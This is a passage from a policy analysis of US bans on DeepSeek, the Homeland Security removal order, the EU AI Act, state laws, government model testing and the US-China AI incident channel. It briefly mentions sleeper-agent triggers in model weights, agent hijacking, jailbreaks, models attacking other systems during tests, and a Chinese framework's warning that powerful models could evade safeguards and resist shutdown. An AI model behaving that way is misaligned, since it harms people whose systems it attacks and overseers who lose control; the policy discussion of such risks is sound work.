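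Nobody could reliably enforce that version of the rule. Finished code has no reliable mark showing which model wrote it, and the programmer may not remember. Even the origins of a complete model can be unclear, as the reports about Cursor's coding model suggest. Gabrielle Hempel, a security strategist at the software company Exabeam, told ITPro that the wording raises "significant questions" about where software comes from, and that the challenge would be making the requirements clear and technically enforceable.

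The order's removal clause mentions third-party products, but its purchasing clause, as Wiley quotes it, covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and "their products". Read literally, the order would let an agency buy a product built on DeepSeek and then require the agency to remove it immediately. KSL and TechRadar both report that the purchasing ban covers such products too, and any sensible official would act as if it did.

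A narrower rule would be easier to follow. The department could limit the phrase to products that contain a DeepSeek model or send data to one. Contractors can check for both by asking their suppliers and watching network traffic. This rule would miss any sabotaged code that a DeepSeek model had written, but agencies need to check code for flaws whether a person or a model wrote it.

### The stated reasons

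Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". Most of the reasons he then gave are about data:

| Stated reason | Applies to DeepSeek's hosted service? | Applies to weights run elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where state agencies have broad powers of access | Yes | No |
| Opening an account gives DeepSeek personal information, and it may track and "digitally fingerprint" users | Yes | No |
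| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | Yes | No |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Yes | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Less directly, since they run on DeepSeek's machines | Yes |

Fingerprinting means recognising a user's device by its combination of settings and features. Mullin argued that the data DeepSeek collects, alone or combined with public information, could give China useful intelligence about American citizens or government programmes. This worry is reasonable even without a documented case of Chinese access, because an agency can refuse a supplier because of the laws in the supplier's country.

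The sources behind the order include DeepSeek's privacy policy, NowSecure's analysis of the iPhone app and a report by a House select committee. The privacy policy is strong evidence because the company wrote it. NowSecure's analysis was about 17 months old when Mullin signed the order, and a test of the current app would have made his case stronger.

The order also distinguishes "DeepSeek-hosted instances" of the models from others, which is more careful than much of the public debate. Four of the five reasons in the table don't apply to a copy on an agency's own server, so the ban on such copies depends mainly on the claim that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

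That claim has the weakest evidence, though it matters most to how much the order covers. Protect AI's scan found nothing wrong with the official R1 files, but it could not have detected a sleeper agent. Hijacking may be the best argument for removing the weights, because CAISI measured it. Mullin doesn't mention it in the passages that Bot Mutiny, ITPro and NDTV Profit quote or summarise.

The order may touch on the complaints about censorship and safeguards, but only in general terms. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports a warning that DeepSeek's models could produce "inaccurate, biased, or harmful content". The other accounts, including Bot Mutiny's detailed one, omit this warning. No account mentions jailbreaks, Party narratives, or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

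If the accounts are complete, the order doesn't address uplift. That isn't a fault in itself, because the Act is about the security of the government's own systems, and helping a stranger grow a pathogen doesn't threaten an agency's network.

CyberScoop fairly points out that some of the data reasons for banning DeepSeek could also apply to American models, since every major chatbot takes in what its users type. The remaining reason, Chinese law, applies equally to Moonshot and Alibaba, which the order doesn't name. An agency that replaced the DeepSeek app with Moonshot's would comply with the order and still send its data to a company under the same law.

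Officials have also accused DeepSeek of copying American models. The National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI said on 8 September 2026 that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American systems to train their own models. Bot Mutiny notes that the order doesn't cite their advisory, which came out six weeks after Mullin signed the order.

### China's reply

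Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, said Beijing opposes "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". She also promised to protect the interests of Chinese companies, according to the TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny relays. Neither that report nor the notice includes a statement from DeepSeek.

Mao's charge of overstretching is hard to defend when applied to the ban on the app. The Chinese government would have good reason to keep an American chatbot off its officials' computers, and the same reasoning applies to keeping DeepSeek's off American officials' computers. The charge is stronger against the clause on third-party products, since that clause may cover software that has no remaining connection to DeepSeek and sends it no data.

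She could also point out that KSL describes the order as one of a series of measures against Chinese technology companies, including import bans on new models of Chinese drones and routers and a planned vote on barring Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. The order is therefore likely part of a general policy on Chinese suppliers, but a ban under such a policy can still be justified for a particular product.

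### The three users

The bans work best at stopping civil servants from pasting official documents, such as a draft budget, into the DeepSeek app at work. In the US Treasury, for instance, the order forbids the app on work computers, and the agency can block it there. The order can't stop an employee from pasting the same budget into the app on a personal phone, though doing so would probably break other rules about official documents.

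Whether a hospital must stop using DeepSeek depends on who owns it. A private hospital in Ohio or Lyon can keep using V4 Pro to summarise patients' records. A federally owned veterans' hospital must delete the model, even from a server with no outside connection. If a private hospital treats veterans under a federal contract, it may have to stop using DeepSeek for that work but can keep using it for other patients.

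The veterans' hospital gives up the arrangement that best protects its patients' data from DeepSeek, but it also avoids the risks of hidden behaviour in the weights and of a DeepSeek agent forwarding records to an attacker. This is a good trade for an agent that reads incoming mail. The benefit is much smaller for a model that drafts discharge letters on an isolated server, and the hospital might reasonably have asked for an exception for that use.

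These bans apply to government devices and federal contracts, so they do not affect someone who has neither but has downloaded the model's weights and wants to hurt people.

### The bans against the four complaints

| Complaint | Device bans | Homeland Security order |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Good protection on official devices, none elsewhere | Good protection in civilian agencies and in contractors' work for them, including against hijacked DeepSeek agents |
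| Censorship | Slight: staff lose one slanted source at work | Slight, though it also reaches products in which staff might not recognise DeepSeek |
| Safeguard | Almost none | Almost none |
| Uplift | None | None |

The bans address data security concerns well because they apply to the people whose information is at risk. Government employees hold secrets, their employer can tell them what to install, and a breach would harm the government.

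The bans limit exposure to DeepSeek's censorship only as a side effect. They stop officials from using DeepSeek at work for a briefing on Taiwan, for example, but don't help citizens who read slanted answers at home. The third-party clause goes slightly further than a device ban, because it could also remove research tools whose users don't know that DeepSeek writes the answers.

The bans stop federal employees from jailbreaking DeepSeek on office computers, but the danger comes from fraudsters and hackers, who use their own machines. The order might put some commercial pressure on DeepSeek to improve its safeguards, but its stated grounds give the company no reason to make its models better at refusing harmful requests. Even if V5 refused every such request, the order would still stand because DeepSeek's servers would still be in China.

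### Removing weights from an agency

Deleting a model from an agency's server solves the problem that the 2018 Act was written for. If the weights contain a hidden trigger, it can't go off in a system that no longer runs them. The agency doesn't have to prove that the trigger exists, which helps because ordinary testing might never find one. The agency loses only the use of one model among many.

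This works because the danger comes from the agency's own copy. Deleting that copy does not prevent misuse by someone who has another one, because DeepSeek's models remain just as available to the public.

DeepSeek is still allowed to publish weights, and websites are still allowed to host them, so an American attacker could download V4.1-Flash as easily the day after the notice appeared as the day before.

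The Chinese government has more control over future releases. In the week before the US notice, according to The Insider, Beijing proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large language models, to its export control list. If those controls applied to published weights, they could keep DeepSeek's next model off foreign computers, though V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash would remain on them.

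## Have the bans taken the place of safety policy?

Bans have been the main government action against DeepSeek in the United States, and no government is known to have acted on the complaint that DeepSeek's models could help someone cause mass harm. But there is no good evidence that the bans caused anyone to neglect safety policy. American opposition to regulating AI and the difficulty of making a company in Hangzhou follow foreign rules better explain the gaps in safety policy.

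Safety policy means rules or programmes that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, require safeguards, or limit the harm a released model can do. Removing DeepSeek from government computers does none of these.

### Which safety measures reach DeepSeek?

| Measure | Does it cover DeepSeek? | Known enforcement against DeepSeek | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes for copyright and training data; the safety duties depend on the model | None | Fines and limits on sale, but copies remain |
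| State laws in California and New York | Only for models trained with far more computation than V3 | None | Copies remain |
| CAISI's testing | Yes, without DeepSeek's consent | CAISI has no power to enforce anything | Tests can still warn people |
| Chinese rules | Yes, but chiefly for its public service in China | None over dangerous capabilities | Copies abroad remain |
| DeepSeek's own framework | Yes, by choice | Only DeepSeek can enforce it | None, since it works before release |
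| US–China incident channel | Only indirectly, because it connects governments | None | A government could use it to report an incident |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the closest thing to a foreign safety law that covers DeepSeek. It requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, explain their abilities and limits to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training material. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

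Publishing the weights exempts a developer from only some of these requirements. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic article on the Commission's guidance, explains that open-source models can avoid some of the paperwork but not the duties on copyright and training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. A standard estimate of that number is

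C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, was therefore probably below it too. V4 Pro would be above it only if its training took at least three times as much computation as V3's. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

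*欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, claims that advanced Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters must meet all the systemic-risk duties. This is wrong, because the Act's threshold is based on computation, not parameter count. V3 has more than nine times 70 billion parameters and is still below the Act's threshold.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply, which applies to R1 but not to V4 Pro or V4.1-Flash.

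On 29 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered safety, security and outside testing, and others covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 the copyright questions, and that some recipients were Chinese. The Commission has not named the Chinese companies, so DeepSeek may have had to answer questions about safety, copyright, or neither.

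A request does not mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission has named only OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models attacked other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats such incidents as the law's first real test.

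*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Commission can also restrict access to a model. That would work well against DeepSeek's app but would come too late for weights that are already published. The prospect of a fine might still persuade DeepSeek to test its next model sooner.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report serious safety incidents to the state. Of these developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's and about 30 times the amount used to train DeepSeek's V3.

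New York's RAISE Act has a similar aim but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so the state cannot enforce it yet. Even if a future DeepSeek model crossed these thresholds, a state attorney general would have to collect a penalty from a company in China. Illinois's SB 315, which is also aimed at advanced AI, would face the same obstacle.

In September 2026, Virkkunen argued that the United States was reaching the same protections as Europe through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*). That may be true for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are headquartered in California, but it is not yet true for DeepSeek.

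### Testing by governments

CAISI needs no permission to test an open-weight model, and it has tested DeepSeek's models several times. But it cannot order a developer to fix a model or delay its release, and it starts testing DeepSeek's models only after the weights are available for anyone to download.

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. It found the model cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. That finding is much more useful to a company choosing a model than to an official trying to prevent an attack.

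European bodies have begun similar work. The EU's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, without special access from the developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026), which relays a Politico report. The project also covers American and European models, so it is harder to dismiss as a campaign against China. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing several Chinese models. Neither body has said whether it is testing DeepSeek's models.

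The Commission told Politico that it has no plans to use Chinese models itself, but its researchers can study them. So a government can keep a model out of its offices and still test how dangerous it is.

### Chinese rules and DeepSeek's promises

The Chinese government could stop DeepSeek from publishing a dangerous model far more easily than any foreign government. But until recently, Chinese rules mostly concerned online services for the Chinese public, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Companies treated the weights they published abroad as research.

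The article cites an analysis by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. Only 3.6% of them, about 31 models, had published safety results. The 857 probably include many minor versions that a company might reasonably not test separately, but 3.6% is still very low.

Attitudes have changed as models have become able to write code and carry out long tasks by themselves. In September 2026 the Chinese standards committee TC260 released a third version of its AI safety framework. It is the first version to warn that the most powerful models could get around their safeguards and resist being shut down. The framework is guidance, so it doesn't bind DeepSeek, but regulators may build on it.

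In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to test their models by attacking them. But the promises were general and set no level of danger at which a company would hold a model back. In September 2025 Clark told Congress that DeepSeek had not publicly committed to "the basics of responsible model development". Clark overlooked the 2024 commitments but was right that DeepSeek had no published framework for deciding when a model was safe to release.

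TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that by early December 2026 DeepSeek had published a risk-management framework with restrictions on releasing weights. The framework covers cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. If a model is at or beyond the frontier in one of these areas, DeepSeek may withhold its weights unless an internal analysis finds a margin of safety.

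This is the most direct answer so far to the complaint about uplift, because it applies before the weights are public, but it has three weaknesses. DeepSeek says it "may" withhold the weights, which leaves it free to publish them. The analysis is internal, so outsiders can't check the margin of safety. The condition also depends on where the frontier is. Concordia AI reportedly rated V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading models in every area it tested, so the new condition would probably not have stopped its release, even if the model had been dangerous.

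Withholding the weights to reduce the risk of catastrophe would also give DeepSeek's ordinary users more reason to complain about data security. A hospital that now runs the model on its own server would have to send its patients' records to DeepSeek or choose another model. DeepSeek could then monitor users and stop those who asked for help with weapons, but only by receiving every user's data in China.

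Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, have tried a different approach by releasing advanced models with weaker hacking abilities, according to the Bulgarian article. If they did this by leaving material out of the training, the protection should last longer than a trained refusal, because an attacker would have to teach the model the missing skills. But defenders lose those skills too.

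### The US–China incident channel

After their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. They are almost the same, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

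The announcements left out nearly all the details that the US-China channel for AI incidents would need to work. The US government did not disclose which incidents count, who would handle reports or how quickly anyone must reply, according to La República's *EE.UU. y China abrirán un "canal de comunicación" para incidentes de IA* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash.

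The channel would most clearly help to prevent a misunderstanding between the two governments. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, the US government could explain that it had not ordered an attack.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Reporting by developers would miss many incidents involving open-weight models. If an agent running on DeepSeek's servers attacked a hospital, DeepSeek could find the attack in its records. But it would know nothing about an attack by the same model running on someone's own machine in Ohio, and both governments might fail to realise that the model was Chinese.

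Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured some minimal safeguards but had not discussed what those would be (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). They did agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither point limits what DeepSeek may publish.

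Before the meeting, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This was a more promising idea because it would at least address the right stage. DeepSeek would benefit from learning how American developers test for biological risks, if the details were safe to share.

### Screening DNA orders

Some safety measures work whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and bacteria, and check who the customer is. Someone with a retrained copy of V4 Pro still needs the physical DNA, so screening can stop them even after every safeguard in the model has failed.

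Trump's AI Action Plan calls for institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen their orders and customers. An attacker without such funding could look for one that doesn't screen. Screening also doesn't prevent hacking. The closest equivalent there is for organisations to fix flaws in their software before attackers find them.

These measures are among the few that would still reduce the danger after someone has published the weights of a truly dangerous model. They are easy to overlook in a debate about DeepSeek because they don't involve China or even AI companies.

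### Were bans the main response to DeepSeek?

The claim that bans took the place of safety policy can mean two different things. The weaker version is that bans were the main action against DeepSeek while the uplift complaint went unanswered.

In the United States, the bans have largely taken the place of safety policy. The Homeland Security order was based on data and security concerns, and the agencies' September warning about the copying of American models was meant to protect American companies' work. CAISI's tests were part of safety policy, but they did not cover uplift and placed no obligation on DeepSeek.

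The claim that bans have replaced safety policy is less true in Europe and South Korea, where privacy regulators demanded more of DeepSeek than any device ban did. The EU also imposes duties that could cover dangerous capabilities, though nobody is known to have enforced them against DeepSeek. Virkkunen has named biological weapons as a future risk, so the Commission is clearly thinking about the subject.

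In early 2025, it was reasonable for a government to ban R1 from its offices and take no action over biological weapons, since Anthropic's own tests found that R1 created no materially new national-security risk. That choice is harder to defend for V4 Pro, which CAISI found about as capable as GPT-5. The first published assessment devoted to V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities came from a consultancy that DeepSeek had paid.

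### Did bans cause governments to neglect safety?

The stronger version of the claim is that governments neglected safety policy because they had banned DeepSeek. Supporting it would take evidence that the bans caused the neglect, such as a legislator saying that a ban made testing unnecessary, Congress dropping a testing bill after an agency banned DeepSeek, or an agency moving staff from testing models to enforcing a ban. Without such evidence, one could compare governments to see whether those that banned DeepSeek later passed fewer safety laws.

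No such statement, dropped bill or transfer of staff is publicly known. This doesn't disprove the claim, since decisions about staff and priorities often leave no public record, but the people making the claim still have to support it with evidence.

The limited evidence suggests they have not. In 2025, with device bans already in place, Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark how Congress could "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems", so she evidently didn't think the bans had settled the matter. New York restricted DeepSeek on state devices in February 2025 and enacted the RAISE Act later that year. CAISI kept testing DeepSeek's models after its own department had banned them from staff equipment. These examples can't show what most officials thought, but they show that a ban and an interest in safety can coexist.

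Defenders of the bans can fairly say that the bans were never meant as safety policy. The law behind the federal order protects the government's own computers, and it would be odd to judge it by whether it stops a terrorist from using DeepSeek at home. This defense does not excuse politicians or think tanks that presented a ban as the answer to every danger from DeepSeek.

Governments also passed safety laws in the same period, which suggests that the bans did not use up all the interest in regulation. But those laws were written mainly with American developers in mind and did little to limit what DeepSeek could release.

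Domestic opposition better explains the lack of federal rules. Adler points out that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from the largest developers, in September 2024. That was four months before R1 came out, so no ban on DeepSeek can have caused the veto. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate later rejected this by 99 votes to 1, but the House vote showed that many members opposed AI rules of any kind.

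Rivalry with China probably contributed to the lack of safety rules. Trump has refused to regulate AI for fear of losing ground to Beijing, according to La República, and after the September summit he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The rivalry also encouraged the bans, so it could have produced both the bans and the lack of safety rules without either causing the other. If so, repealing every ban on DeepSeek would not make a testing law more likely.

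Governments can have some influence over a developer outside their jurisdiction, though they can do little about weights that are already public. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority closed a case against DeepSeek after the company agreed to warn users, in Italian, that its answers might be false. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the commitments, which also included better filtering of training data and further training to reduce false answers. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out.

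Changes to training would reach everyone who downloads a later model, including people outside Italy. A foreign regulator had therefore used ordinary consumer law to obtain a promise about how DeepSeek builds its models. The promise concerned mistakes in chatbot answers, and DeepSeek might resist much harder if a regulator tried to stop a major release. But it has a reason to cooperate as long as it wants European customers.

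### Anthropic's proposals

When Stevens asked how to get foreign models tested, Clark recommended tighter export controls on advanced chips and a stronger CAISI, but did not propose a legal duty on DeepSeek.

Chip controls work by slowing development, because training and running large models takes enormous numbers of chips. Clark wrote that DeepSeek's founder had admitted to a fourfold disadvantage in computing power. DeepSeek also reportedly delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Clark objected to American sales of the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that he said was still very good for running models. He also wanted more money for the officials who catch smugglers, citing a $390 million scheme in Singapore to send servers to DeepSeek.

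If the controls succeed, Chinese developers will reach dangerous capabilities later, and governments will have more time to prepare. But the controls apply to dangerous and harmless models alike, and they have no effect on weights people already have. The delay may also be modest. Anthropic estimated that R1 was about six months behind American models in early 2025, and CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. They used different methods, and nobody knows how close DeepSeek would have come with unlimited chips. Still, the gap did not obviously widen over more than a year of controls.

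Clark's second proposal was for CAISI to test all advanced models, especially those from authoritarian countries, "before widespread deployment". American developers can give CAISI early access, but DeepSeek has no obligation to. Once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can use them while CAISI is still testing. Testing a model that is already public can still help biologists and network operators know what to prepare for, and help American cloud companies decide whether to host it. It would help with the uplift complaint only if CAISI published a test of uplift, which more money alone would not guarantee.

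### Adler's proposals

Adler wants testing to be compulsory. He argues that when testing is voluntary, a company that delays a model to test it properly may lose customers to one that doesn't. He wants the law to specify which models need tests, using objective measures such as the amount of computation or data, and perhaps to set a minimum testing period. Every developer under the law would then face the same delay.

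This proposal would be hard to apply to DeepSeek. V3 performed about as well as leading American models with relatively little computation, so a threshold high enough to spare small companies might also have missed V3. A lower threshold would catch more harmless models. Lawmakers could add a test of ability, as the EU has, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law required testing it. An American law would also be much harder to enforce against DeepSeek than against American companies.

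Adler accepts that domestic law is not enough, and he calls for an international agreement on how countries develop AI and what abilities they allow it to have. He argues that winning a race would not make anyone safe, because other countries would soon build the same dangerous systems. The United States and China share an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists, and countries have agreed to ban chemical weapons before.

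The comparison with chemical weapons is imperfect because an agreement on AI would be harder to check. Inspectors can visit a chemical plant and count its stocks, but a company can copy a model's weights in minutes and store them anywhere. The politics are also unfavourable. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

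A narrower agreement would be easier to check. Both governments could require their developers to test a model for help with biological weapons before publishing its weights. Because releases are public, each side would know when the other's companies had published a model and could ask to see the test results. The agreement would not reveal models that companies kept secret, but terrorists could not download those.
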